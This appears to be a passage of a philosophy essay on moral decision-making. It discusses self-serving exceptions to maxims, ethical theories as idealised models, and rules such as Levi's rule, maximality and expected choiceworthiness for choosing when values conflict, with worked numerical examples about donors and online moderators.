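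Graham also thinks that Smith asks too much when she requires firm belief. Suppose you know only that pressing a button is equally likely to do some good or do nothing. If you accept that you ought to produce the most good, you will press it, and you will have used your theory to decide. He concludes that we can treat uncertainty as Smith treats mistakes, as a limitation of people and not a fault in theories. His example is convincing because pressing the button cannot do harm. It is less clear what the man with the secret should do under the same theory, since telling the sister might help or might be a disaster, and "do what is best" gives him no way to compare those chances. The man could still use a maxim about secrets, whether or not it is part of the true moral code.

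### Self-serving exceptions and closed rules

People may override a maxim for bad reasons. In the dictator game, a researcher gives one participant some money and lets her decide how much to share with a stranger. People tend to share a smaller proportion when the sum is larger. Someone might give away $5 out of $10, but only $200 out of $500. Agrawal and Danks say that their model predicts this, because people have more reason to consider an exception to the rule of sharing fairly when more money is at stake. They add that they are not claiming the exception is morally right. But the example is worrying for a method of making moral decisions, because the high stakes that prompt someone to reconsider the rule also tempt her to break it.

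The model assumes that thinking never makes a decision worse, apart from the time it takes. That is true only if the thinking is honest. Consider a woman whose maxim is to give a tenth of her pay to famine relief every month. In one month out of ten she has a genuine reason to skip it, perhaps a sick relative to support. Skipping then does 100 units of good, and in any other month it does 100 units of harm. If she could always tell the difference, thinking about it each month would be worth 10 units on average. Now suppose she always recognises a genuine reason, but in a fifth of the other months she talks herself into skipping. The monthly average becomes

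0.1 × 100 - 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = -8.

She would do better never to think about it, even if thinking took no time. Thinking would help her only if she fooled herself in fewer than one in nine of the months when she ought to give.

Dennett defends closed rules for a different reason, which is that people need a way to end deliberation. He imagines a philosophy department that has promised a fellowship to the best graduate student in the country and receives 250,000 applications. Reading them all would use up the prize money. The members might discard most of them by a crude test such as average grades, draw lots to cut the rest to 50 or 100, and read those carefully. They will almost certainly miss the best candidate, and someone could always propose a better test, but at some point they have to stop arguing. Dennett thinks people need "conversation-stoppers" for the same reason, such as "But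 that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". Such remarks appeal to reason but also discourage further reasoning. Without them, he argues, people could not deal with the thousand cries for help that reach them every day.

Sometimes other people need to know that you will not reconsider. Dennett borrows a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Everyone does best if nobody pushes, but if you think each of the other 19 has a 12% chance of pushing, the chance that they all hold back is less than 9%. Holding back is then worth about $88 on average, which is less than the $100 you get for pushing, so you should push. The others can work this out too, and each person's doubts give the others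 more reason to doubt. Twenty people who followed a fixed rule of never pushing would each get $1,000.

Refusing to question rules also protects bad ones, such as Huck's principle about property. Dennett acknowledges this danger and says that no rule should be completely closed to reflection. One way to respect both points is to choose when to reflect. The woman could refuse to reconsider her rule on payday, when she wants the money, and review it every January with a friend who gains nothing from the answer. This is close to Hare's division between critical and intuitive thinking, with set times for each.

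Some emergencies, such as a child drowning in a pond, can't wait for a review of the rules in January. In an emergency, a person might allow herself to break a closed rule only if doing so requires a sacrifice from her, as when wading in to save the child would ruin her shoes. That would prevent most self-serving exceptions, but it doesn't reliably identify good ones, since Himmler's officers also thought they were making a sacrifice when they overrode their pity.

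## Ethical theories as imperfect models

A maxim is a simplification that people use knowing it will sometimes be wrong. Some philosophers view whole ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, in much the same way. They compare these theories to scientific models, which can be useful even when they contradict each other.

### Two models of water

A model is a deliberately simplified representation that someone studies in order to learn about something else. Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, gives the example of an equation for the fish in a pond. Let N be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. Then

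N next month = 4 × N this month × (1 - N this month).

A small fish population almost quadruples in a month, but crowding slows its growth as the pond fills. A pond at 10% of capacity reaches 36% after one month and 92% after two. The equation leaves out fishing and differences between individual fish, and it treats time as a series of whole months.

Roussos calls such changes idealisations. Some leave out a real feature, as when an astronomer treats a planet as a point with no size. Others add a false one, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless. Idealisations make a model manageable, but they can produce artefacts, which are results that come from the model rather than from the thing it represents. In the pond equation, a pond that is exactly half full becomes full after a month and has no fish a month later. This extinction is an artefact, so it would be a poor reason for an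 ecologist to restock the pond.

Scientists build models for particular purposes, so they often have several models of the same thing. In an example Roussos borrows from the philosopher of science Paul Teller, physicists treat water as a continuous substance to predict waves, and as a collection of moving particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads. These descriptions can't both be literally true, but each works well within its range.

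A person can use both models without believing a contradiction. She can believe that water behaves like a continuous substance when waves pass through it and like a collection of particles when ink spreads in it. Someone who treats utilitarianism and Kantian ethics as models could avoid contradiction in the same way, by believing only that each is reliable for certain questions.

### Models in ethics

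Roussos argues that much of normative ethics, the study of what is right and good, is already modelling, although few of the philosophers who do it describe it that way. They invent short cases to stand for many real ones, and they assume that "other things are equal" when in life they seldom are. One of his examples is a case that Derek Parfit took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines that he has two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. He can move to a city, where the second child could have special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit used numbers to represent how well off each child would be:

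| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

Moral views then become rules about these numbers. A utilitarian adds them up and chooses the suburb, where the total is 34 instead of 30. An egalitarian who cares only about the gap between the children chooses the city, where the gap is 10 instead of 16. A prioritarian gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The suburb gives the first child five extra units and the city gives the second child one, so she chooses the city only if a unit for the second child counts more than five times as much as a unit for the first.

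Parfit warned that such figures look more precise than any real comparison between two lives could be. A careful modeller therefore changes the figures slightly to see which conclusions still hold. Roussos calls this sensitivity analysis and does not see ethicists using it widely. If the second child would be at 9.5 in the suburb instead of 9, the prioritarian chooses the city only if she counts that child's benefits more than ten times as much as the first child's. If the second child would be at 8, anything over two and a half times is enough. So the table helps show what utilitarians and prioritarians disagree about, but it is too crude to settle which home a prioritarian should choose.

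A model may also be reliable only for certain kinds of question. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve criticised prioritarianism with a case about only one child, who may or may not become disabled. With Parfit's figures and equal chances, the child can expect 17 units in the suburb (the average of 25 and 9) and 15 in the city. A prioritarian who gives enough extra weight to the worse outcome would choose the city, although the suburb is the better prospect for the only person affected. Roussos suggests that a prioritarian could treat her view as a model for weighing different people's interests against each other, which would put a case with one person outside its range. This limit follows from the model's purpose, so it is more than an excuse.

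Roussos also applies his account to population ethics, where Gustaf Arrhenius proved his impossibility theorems following the mere addition paradox. The theorems concern welfare alone, with everything else held equal. Roussos says that unless a model with such idealisations reveals something general about value, the theorems do not rule out a theory that fits all our judgements. Even if it does, he thinks population ethicists could use different theories for different problems, as physicists do with quantum field theory and general relativity because nobody has managed to combine the two. A government planning for the next 30 years, for instance, will not have to compare ten excellent lives with ten million barely worth living, so it could use a ranking that gives absurd results about such populations, provided that nobody uses the ranking to compare them.

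Roussos (2022) mainly interpreted what ethicists do and did not claim that modelling is better than other methods. *A plea for modelling in ethics* (Bykvist and Roussos, 2025) goes further and argues that ethicists should use modelling more widely. Models are more local and less ambitious than theories, so people can build one without first agreeing on the foundations of ethics. Two sides in a dispute can also use the same model to state their principles precisely and find where they differ. In the two-child case, the utilitarian and the prioritarian would find that they disagree only about how much a unit for the worse-off child should count.

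### Idealised norms of rationality

Some of the rules people use to criticise inconsistency may also be idealisations. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that the supposed norms of rationality in logic, epistemology and decision theory are very often only convenient idealisations. He compares them with the assumptions that fluids cannot be compressed, populations grow at constant rates, and astronomers can ignore the gravity of distant bodies.

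Decision theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Roussos treats transitivity as a real norm, so he thinks people with cyclic preferences ought to change them. But he thinks theorists assume completeness only to simplify the mathematics, knowing that real people's preferences are incomplete. On this view, a donor who has no opinion about whether a clinic or a school is better has done nothing wrong. This fits the finding that a trader can exploit cyclic preferences more easily than incomplete ones.

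Colyvan's point is harder to apply to consistency itself. To simplify her theory, a theorist may assume that people notice every contradiction in their views. She may also think that people who notice a contradiction have a reason to change their minds. The assumption is an idealisation, but the claim about reasons could still be true.

### Choosing a theory by the problem

In *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics*, Suikkanen argues that consequentialism and contractualism are frameworks that can each accommodate almost any moral view. If so, philosophers cannot refute them in the usual way, by finding a case in which the theory gives the wrong answer. Contractualists judge acts by the moral code to which people have the weakest objections. Suppose you think breaking a promise is wrong because it is disrespectful. A consequentialist can agree by counting the disrespect as a bad consequence,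 and a contractualist can agree by treating it as a strong objection to any code that permits the act. Even someone who thinks typing thank-you notes is wrong could be a contractualist, if she held that receiving a typed note is enough of a burden to justify rejecting any code that allows them.

Suikkanen argues that if every plausible set of moral judgements fits some version of each theory, it makes no sense to ask which theory is true. He suggests treating the theories as methods for thinking about difficult problems, and using whichever one helps people make progress, for instance by clarifying a question or identifying the considerations that matter.

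He recommends consequentialism for climate policy because each policy affects billions of people in uncertain ways, and economists and ethicists already argue productively about risk, biodiversity, and how much future benefits should count. For a difficult promise he prefers contractualism, because only a few people are involved and it is easy to consider each person's possible objections. When we are already certain of the answer, as with torturing babies for fun, we should use that conviction to rule out bad versions of the theories instead of applying either one. Applying theories selectively also answers the old complaint that people who constantly applied an ethical theory would exhaust themselves and do worse by its own standard.

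Douglas Portmore objects that two theories with identical verdicts can still disagree about what makes an act wrong. Suikkanen replies with a remark by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who could not believe that torturing babies is wrong because a code that nobody could reasonably reject forbids it. More plausibly, it is wrong because it hurts them, which consequentialists and contractualists can both accept. But this reply gives up something that attracts many people to an ethical theory, the hope that it will explain what lying, theft and cruelty have in common. A framework that fits any set of answers can't explain why these answers are the right ones.

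### Breadth, depth and a budget

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a theory might suit one problem better than another. It represents a moral situation as a network, in which the points are the people or groups who matter morally and the lines show who affects whom. A limited agent has to decide how detailed a network to use (breadth, b) and how far ahead to look (depth, H). Breadth is the number of points plus the number of lines, and depth is the number of steps for which the agent traces the consequences.

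Their example is a small online community with two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who has links to all four. The extremists also have a link to each other, as do the moderates, so there are five points and six lines, and the full network has a breadth of 11. A moderator can impose sanctions once, at the start. A sanction immediately makes a person less polarised and less influential, but it also creates resentment, which polarises that person again and spreads through the network before it slowly fades. At each step the community gets a negative score for how polarised people are and how much neighbours disagree. Each step counts 10% less than the one before. Totals closer to zero are better:

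| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -0.765 | -0.297 | -0.088 |
| 10 | -1.304 | -0.581 | -0.715 |
| No limit | -1.348 | -0.634 | -0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, which quickly reduces the extremists' effect on the moderates. If she looks ten steps ahead, she leaves the connector alone because she can see that resentment would spread through all the connector's links. With no limit on how far ahead she looks, sanctioning only the extremists is better than sanctioning both by about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues call this difference "regret", meaning how much worse the chosen act is than the best one when all the consequences count.

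Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, she cannot sanction the extremists alone. However far ahead she looks, her best remaining option is to sanction all three, and her regret is again about 0.32.

She can't simply add more detail and more foresight, because she pays for both out of one budget. Kanwal and colleagues use a simplified formula:

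cost = αb + βbH^p

Here α is the cost of representing each point or line, β is the cost of tracing its effects, and p, which is at least 1, determines how quickly that cost grows with the number of steps. To see how the trade-off works, set all three to 1, so that the cost is b × (1 + H), and give the moderator a budget of 45. Counting only links between different groups, she has these choices:

| Network | Breadth | Steps she can afford | Whom she sanctions | Regret |
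|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five people separately | 11 | 3 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 5 | 8 | Extremists only | 0 |
| Extremists with connector, moderates | 3 | 14 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |

The middle network is best. With the most detailed network, she can't look far enough ahead to discover the resentment. With the coarsest, she can look much further ahead, but the best option is no longer available to her.

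Kanwal and colleagues then treat ethical theories as strategies for allocating such a budget. Care ethics, the least familiar of the five, emphasises relationships between people who depend on each other.

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How its users choose | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Add up everyone's welfare | Many people with little effect on each other |
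| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rule out forbidden acts first | Limited situations with strict rules |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Compare how the worst-off person fares | A few people and serious objections |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Follow dispositions learned earlier | No time to think |
| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Consider effects on relationships | People who closely depend on each other |

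On this account, two people with the same values can disagree because one distinguishes more people while the other looks further ahead. Someone who relies on virtue ethics at the pond and on utilitarian reasoning when choosing between relief funds may also be using her limited time well, even though the two theories conflict.

Kanwal and colleagues admit that these descriptions are caricatures. Their formula for effort also leaves out the work of searching through possible plans. If the moderator could choose again at each step which of the five people to sanction, she would have 32 options per step and about 1.1 trillion possible plans over eight steps. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that the number of plans can grow exponentially, but they use the simpler formula to isolate the trade-off between breadth and depth.

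The most important assumption Kanwal and colleagues make is that there is one true welfare function, which the agent already knows. Real defenders of these theories would disagree even with unlimited resources. Suppose that one policy gives four people 10 units of welfare each and a fifth person 2, while another gives all five people 7. A utilitarian chooses the first policy, by 42 to 35. A contractualist who compares the worst-off people chooses the second, by 7 to 2. More detail and more foresight would not resolve this disagreement. Kanwal and colleagues accept that some moral disagreement is about welfare itself, but they define true value as a sum over time, the same sum that their utilitarian calculates. So with a big enough budget the utilitarian strategy has no regret, while the contractualist strategy may still have some. This result follows from how they set up the problem and is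 not evidence for utilitarianism.

### Checking a model against judgements

An ecologist can test the pond equation by counting fish. Roussos says that in ethics the data are almost always our considered moral judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people sometimes reverse these judgements within a week, so they are much less dependable than fish counts. A model that fits them closely may also fit the mistakes in them.

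Scientists often use some of their data to adjust a model and keep the rest to test it. Roussos is not sure whether ethics has a parallel. A person could create one by writing down her judgements about some new cases before working out what her model implies about them. This would expose a model that she had tailored to the old cases, though it would not reveal a prejudice that runs through all her judgements. Suikkanen relies on the judgements we are most certain of, which are probably more stable. But by his own argument, every major theory has versions that fit them, so we can't use them to decide which theory to apply to a problem we find hard.

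Parts of some ethical models can be tested empirically. For example, an online platform could measure whether well-connected people become resentful after a sanction and how far the resentment spreads. But experiments can't determine how bad it is for neighbours to disagree, or how much next year should count compared with today.

Wagner (2023), in *Ethical theories as multiple models*, suggested that clinicians could use several ethical theories as simplified models, each highlighting a different aspect of a case. Hardman and Hutchinson (2023), in *Whose models?*, reply that this begs the question. Ecologists can agree in advance on what is relevant to the size of a fish population, but people disagree about what is ethically relevant, so whoever decides what to leave out of an ethical model has already taken a side. Hardman and Hutchinson also ask why a doctor would study a simplified version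 of a situation when she has the real one in front of her.

The moderator who groups the connector with the extremists is a good example of the first problem. She has decided that all three deserve the same treatment before comparing any options, but this looks like a decision about how to draw a diagram. The archaeologist comparison is less convincing for a limited agent. A doctor can't attend to everything about her patient, so she will leave things out even if she never uses a model. If she writes down what she considered, a colleague can at least point out what is missing.

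### Where a model stops being reliable

Roussos holds that the range of cases a model applies to depends on its purpose and its idealisations. Arrhenius asks why anyone should trust a theory in other situations if it permits torturing children in some. Roussos answers that all the available models go wrong somewhere. He adds that a modeller must have principled reasons for the limits she sets, and can't excuse every failure by saying "it is just a model". We should prefer a second model if it does equally well in the cases that both cover and also gets the torture cases right. That is good advice when a better model exists, but often people have only several flawed models that fail in different cases.

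Physicists can model water in a sea wave as continuous, even though it is made of particles, because there are so many particles that the gaps between them make no difference. The particle model explains why this works, and physicists can use it to estimate when the gaps would start to matter. Ethicists, by contrast, have no agreed theory that explains when utilitarianism or contractualism will go wrong.

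A person using a model may still get some warning that she is near its limits. The moderator who looks only two steps ahead sees no sign of trouble, since the broader sanction leads by 0.21. But its lead falls to 0.15 over four steps and 0.04 over six, and over seven it is slightly behind. If she noticed the lead shrinking, she would have a reason to look further ahead before her answer changed.

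She could also vary the assumptions, as Roussos recommends. If each step counts 30% less than the one before, instead of 10% less, sanctioning the connector too is better however far ahead she looks, with a final total of about -0.29 against -0.37. The delayed resentment still occurs, but it counts too little to change the decision. So the claim that short-sighted moderators choose badly depends on the model's assumption about how much the future matters.

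### Convenient choices

If people may use a different theory for each problem, they can pick whichever one suits them. For example, a woman might promise £500 to a friend and then receive a famine appeal. When the friend asks for the money, she reasons as a consequentialist and concludes that the money would do more good elsewhere. When she reads the appeal, she reasons as a contractualist who considers only the people she deals with, and concludes that nobody has a complaint against her. Both methods have respectable defenders, but by switching between them she keeps the £500.

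Suikkanen can object that she has chosen the wrong way round. By his criteria, contractualism suits a promise between friends, and consequentialism is more promising for a problem that affects millions. He also advises us to be sceptical of any answer that depends on a contrived account of value or reasons whose only merit is that it yields that answer. An account of reasons on which starving strangers can never object to anything would probably qualify. He also complains that students usually apply only the most basic version of a theory when they should compare several.

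These safeguards are fairly loose. She could find grounds for using either method, because a famine is a large and uncertain problem but the appeal is also a simple request to one person. She would be less likely to choose a method just to save money if she picked one before working out what it would cost her, or asked which one she would want a stranger with £500 to use. Neither precaution guarantees a correct answer.

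### Standards that were never meant as advice

Many philosophers would reject the comparison with models. On the orthodox view, which Suikkanen used to hold, an ethical theory is a standard of rightness, so it describes what matters and is not meant as advice. Holly Smith (2022) notes in *Moral Decision Guides* that many philosophers leave advice to a separate tier of decision guides.

Richard Yetter Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism*, also limits the scope of a theory of right action, arguing that someone can be a consequentialist about action, or even a utilitarian, and still need other ideas to explain the rest of moral life. In particular, he denies that a person's decision method should be judged only by whether it promotes value.

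Theories of what makes acts right are meant to cover every right act, so they cannot avoid contradicting each other by applying to different cases. If a utilitarian and a Kantian give conflicting accounts, at least one of them is mistaken, even if both accounts are useful. This objection counts against Suikkanen's claim that we should stop asking which theory is correct. It applies less to the framework of Kanwal and colleagues, because their true welfare function already serves as a standard and their strategies are decision methods. A person could likewise use several theories as models for deciding what to do, while believing that only one standard is correct and being unsure which.

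Someone who accepts all four statements about the drowning child could treat the principle about distance as reliable in most cases but not all. That would remove the contradiction, but she would still have to decide whether the principle holds in the case of the relief fund's letter.

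## Choosing when values still conflict

An appeal letter has a closing date, and the donor who opens it may not have settled which of her principles to trust. Suppose she cares about her duties to people near her and also about helping wherever the need is greatest. Her employer will double one gift to one charity if she names it by midnight. She scores her options from 0 to 10 on each scale:

| Gift | Duties to people nearby | Help where need is greatest |
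|---|---|---|
| X: the hospice that nursed her father | 10 | 0 |
| Y: famine relief | 0 | 10 |
| Z: a national children's charity | 4 | 4 |

She accepts both scales but has no view about how much each should count. The American philosopher Isaac Levi wrote *Hard Choices* (1986) about decisions like hers.

### Levi's rule and a weaker one

Levi thought that a person's values limit how she may rank her options but seldom leave only one ranking. In the chapter *Value Structures*, he gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money and believes in paying debts. Jones must rank both paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying. His principle doesn't require him to prefer one way of paying to the other, or to rank them equally.

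Levi's rule, which he sketches in the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge*, is to choose only an option that comes out best under at least one ranking that your values permit. If the donor permits every way of weighting her two scales, she can check each option by varying the weights:

| Weight on people nearby | X | Y | Z at (4, 4) | Z at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 6 |
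| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

At every weighting, either X or Y scores at least 5. Z, the gift to the children's charity, scores only 4, so it is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. If Z scored 6 on both scales, it would be best whenever the weight on people nearby was between 40% and 60%, and Levi's rule would allow all three gifts.

A weaker rule, maximality, excludes an option only if another option is better under every permitted ranking, which here means better on both scales. X is worse than Z for people in greatest need, and Y is worse than Z for people nearby, so maximality allows Z at both (4, 4) and (6, 6).

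Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives a political version of the donor's case. George and Tony are partners in the Iraq War. George would most like to stay the course and least like to leave at once, Tony has the opposite ranking, and both put a phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi's rule forbids the phased withdrawal if it is less than halfway from worst to best for both men. The rule also forbids some options that are below halfway on only one scale, though Levi treats the halfway test as exact. For example, an option that scores 3 on one of the donor's scales and 6 on the other is never best, since at equal weights it scores 4.5 and the best option scores 5. In her case, the exact test is whether the two scores add up to at least 10.

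### What the rules assume

The donor can apply maximality if she can rank her options on each scale, but Levi's rule also requires her to judge how far apart they are. If she knows that Z comes second on both scales but not whether it is nearer the top or the bottom, she can't apply Levi's rule. Neither rule requires her to say how many points of helping neighbours are worth one point of relieving famine, as long as she permits every weighting. Doubling all the scores on the second scale would change the weights at which each gift has the highest total, but not which gifts have the highest total under at least one weighting.

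Levi also assumes that anyone who permits two rankings should permit every weighted average of them. He argues that an average preserves every comparison on which the two rankings agree, and that refusing to consider it closes one's mind too early. Without this assumption, the donor could permit only the two extremes, with all the weight on one scale or the other, and Levi's rule would then exclude the compromise Z even at (9, 9).

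The argument is harder to apply when people disagree about facts as well as values. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, in such cases, averaging two people's overall rankings does not preserve everything they agree on. Levi replies that we should average their probabilities and their values separately, and consider each combination of the two. A donor who is unsure both how to weigh her scales and how much good the relief fund does would have the same problem.

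Levi's reason for rejecting Z is easier to see if the donor can toss a coin between X and Y. Before it lands, she can expect 5 on each scale, which is better than Z's 4 on each, so maximality excludes Z too. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss Peter Walley's theorem that Levi's rule and maximality always agree if the options include all such mixtures and the set of permitted probabilities includes its end points. The theorem is about conflicting probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for conflicting weights. Whether to rule out Z therefore depends partly on whether a coin toss is an acceptable way to choose. The donor might object that once the coin lands, she will have done nothing for one of her values, and that she would rather do something for both. If her employer let her split the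 money, and half a gift did half as much good, she could get 5 on each scale for certain and would have no reason to choose Z.

Schervish and colleagues compare both rules with a more cautious one, which takes each option's lowest score under any permitted ranking and selects the option for which that score is highest. With weights between 25% and 75%, X and Y could each score as low as 2.5, while Z always scores 4. The cautious rule therefore selects Z, the gift that Levi's rule forbids.

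In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley prefers maximality to Levi's rule because Levi's rule can forbid an option that it would allow against each alternative alone. It would let the donor choose Z if the only alternative were X, since Z beats X whenever people nearby get less than 40% of the weight. It would also allow Z if the only alternative were Y, but it forbids Z when all three are available. Bradley finds this as odd as a diner who would accept steak if the only alternative were fish, or if it were chicken, but not when the menu has all three. Levi accepts this result. His position seems reasonable in the donor's case, because Z is the only gift that does anything for people in the greatest need when the alternative is X, but Y is a far better way to help them when it is available.

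Maximality has the opposite fault of being too lenient. It would allow a gift that scored 0.1 on both scales, because X scores lower on one and Y on the other. Bradley admits that it allows options that are almost, but not quite, worse in every respect. He suggests reading such rules only as lists of what to reject. A vegetarian who crosses out the meat dishes on a menu may still prefer some of the remaining dishes to others. On this reading, the donor can safely reject whatever maximality excludes. Levi's rule excludes more, but she can rely on it only if she accepts his assumptions. After applying either rule, she may still have several gifts left.

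### Permitted choices that add up badly

Both rules apply to each decision in isolation. Suppose the same offer comes every year, with Z, the children's charity, at (6, 6), and the donor chooses the hospice this year and famine relief next year. Both rules allow both choices. Her two gifts total 10 on each scale, but two gifts to the children's charity would have totaled 12 on each.

With Z at (4, 4), the weaker rule can lead her to make the opposite mistake. It allows her to choose Z twice, for a total of 8 on each scale, when giving to the hospice one year and famine relief the next would have produced 10.

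She could also lose by changing her mind, much as someone with cyclic preferences loses to a money pump. Suppose she has pledged to a charity at (6, 6), switches to the hospice at (10, 0), and then switches to a charity at (4, 4). Both rules allow each switch when she compares only those two charities, but she ends up with a charity that scores lower on both scales than her first.

Her choices go wrong because she uses different weights each time. To prefer the hospice to (6, 6), she has to put at least 60% of the weight on people nearby. To prefer (4, 4) to the hospice, she can put no more than 40% there, so no single weighting supports both choices. She could avoid this by writing down roughly what weighting would justify her choice and keeping to it until she has a reason to change. Equal weights would still let her alternate between the hospice and famine relief when Z is at (4, 4), because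 the two tie. The weighting may be somewhat arbitrary, and she needn't believe it is correct, as long as it stops her later choices from undoing the earlier ones.

### Methods for moral uncertainty

Philosophers have proposed other decision methods for people who are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose the donor is now 55% sure that only duties to people nearby matter to her choice, and 45% sure that only need matters. Each column of scores then shows how good the gifts are according to one of these views.

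One method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty* for cases where the views' scores are comparable. For each option, the donor multiplies each view's score by her confidence in that view and adds the results. The hospice gets 5.5, famine relief 4.5, and the children's charity either 4 or 6.

A simpler method is for her to follow her favourite theory, the one she thinks most likely to be correct. She then gives to the hospice, whatever the other view implies.

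Nick Bostrom suggested a third method in 2009, an imaginary parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain as though each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats, although the option with the most votes actually wins. If Z is at (6, 6), the delegates who care about people nearby expect 5.5 from a vote and the others expect 4.5, so both sides agree on Z. If Z is at (4, 4), both sides expect more from a vote, so they hold one and the majority chooses the hospice.

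| Method | Z at (4, 4) | Z at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | X | Z |
| Favourite theory | X | X |
| Moral parliament | X | Z |
| Levi's rule, all weightings permitted | X or Y | X, Y or Z |
| Maximality, all weightings permitted | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z |

The methods for moral uncertainty usually pick one gift, but they need more information. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the donor has to assume that 10 points on one view matter as much as 10 points on the other. If points on the second view mattered twice as much, famine relief would score 9 and win easily. An unlikely view can also determine the result if its stakes are high enough. A view with a 1% chance of being right and 10,000 points at stake contributes 100 points to the total, far more than anything else in the table.

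Following a favourite theory avoids these comparisons, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. The choice of favourite also depends on how the donor counts theories. If she divides the view about people nearby into two versions, at 30% and 25%, her favourite becomes the view about need, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. The parliament handles both problems better, but its results depend on bargaining rules that nobody has fully worked out.

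A person whose values contradict each other can't apply any of the three methods directly, because they all require each view to be internally consistent. Taken as one view, the four statements about the drowning child imply both that she must give and that she need not, so they provide no usable score for giving. She could instead treat each maximal consistent subset of her values as a separate view. If she is sure that exactly one statement is false but has no idea which, each of the four subsets has a probability of 25%, and only one of them implies that she must give. On the first method, she should still give if wrongly refusing would be more than three times as bad as giving unnecessarily, which is probably true when a child's life is weighed against a pair of shoes.

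She has made progress only by treating her four beliefs as hypotheses, and not everyone with a conflict can honestly do that. For example, someone who has promised conflicting lifts to her neighbour and her sister is certain that she made both promises, and probably certain that both count, rather than 50% sure of each.

Levi would object to these methods more fundamentally, because he held that value judgements are neither true nor false, so a person can't assign probabilities to them. If she did, he argued, she could average the rankings into one and would no longer be undecided between them. Many philosophers reject his premise, but even they should distinguish being 55% sure that only people nearby matter from being sure that both groups matter and giving people nearby 55% of the weight. The calculation is the same in both cases, but in the first, further argument might show that one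 scale should count for nothing, while in the second, the donor already knows that both should count.

The other difficulty is computation. The donor needs only six scores for three gifts and two views, but she made them up in a minute. Working out what a utilitarian view implies about every combination of relief projects would take her far longer than she has. The parliament and expected choiceworthiness both require scores from every view. Following a favourite theory takes the least computation of the three because it requires a verdict from only one view, but a limited agent may not be able to work out even that. In practice she has to use rough estimates, so she should doubt those as well as the views. Levi's rule also needs scores, but maximality can work with orderings alone. With 20 options, that means comparing at most 190 pairs on each scale.

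### Settling the case and leaving the theory open

Judges often have to decide cases together although they disagree about the foundations of law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that they usually do this by agreeing on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling which deeper principle is correct. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this keeps a society stable and lets people with different convictions show each other respect. In a lecture with the same title, he suggests that such agreements matter well beyond the law, including in democratic discussion. The lecture opens with Mill's remark that happiness is too complex and indefinite to pursue directly. Mill went on to say that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

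Suppose three trustees are deciding whether to pay for lead testing in local schools. One wants to maximise welfare, another thinks children have a right to protection, and the third is following her religion. Because the tests are cheap and lead permanently damages children's brains, all three can vote for testing without having to explain why that damage is bad.

A person can also use this approach when her own principles conflict. If she is torn between utilitarianism and a belief in rights, she can decide about the lead tests without choosing between them, because both lead to the same answer for much the same everyday reasons. This suits an agent with limited cognition, who can skip the theoretical question whenever it wouldn't change her decision.

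But it works only when her principles converge on a result. The donor's two scales favour different gifts, and attending to the details won't make the hospice a good way to relieve famine. If Z scored 6 on both scales, she might settle on it as a reasonable way to serve both values. She might settle on Z just as easily if it scored 4 on both, but Levi would say it was the wrong option to choose.

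Agreement is also weak evidence that a decision is right. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours could have agreed to return Jim to Miss Watson, some because of the law, some property, and some scripture. People who settle cases one at a time, for narrow reasons, may not notice when two of their decisions conflict. The trustee who funded the clinic and bought shares in the smelter could have given a good low-level reason for each.

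Related advice for people who want to argue about a moral question without first choosing a theory is to start from the least doubtful norm available. We can be more certain that the law should never permit slavery than we are of any theory that explains why. Theories are also often too abstract to help. For example, "Never treat people merely as means" does not settle whether an emergency department should first treat the patients who arrived earliest, those in the greatest danger, or those most likely to recover.

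The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion works this way. She asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people are confident that it would be permissible to disconnect him. Thomson then argues that many unwanted pregnancies are similar in the ways that matter. Someone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference or give up a judgement they were sure of, and they can do either without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

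The conclusion of such an argument can be much less certain than the norm it starts from. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that letting the nearby child drown is wrong, but only 70% sure that distance makes no moral difference and 70% sure that the two cases differ only in distance. The probability that all three claims are true could then be as low as 39%.

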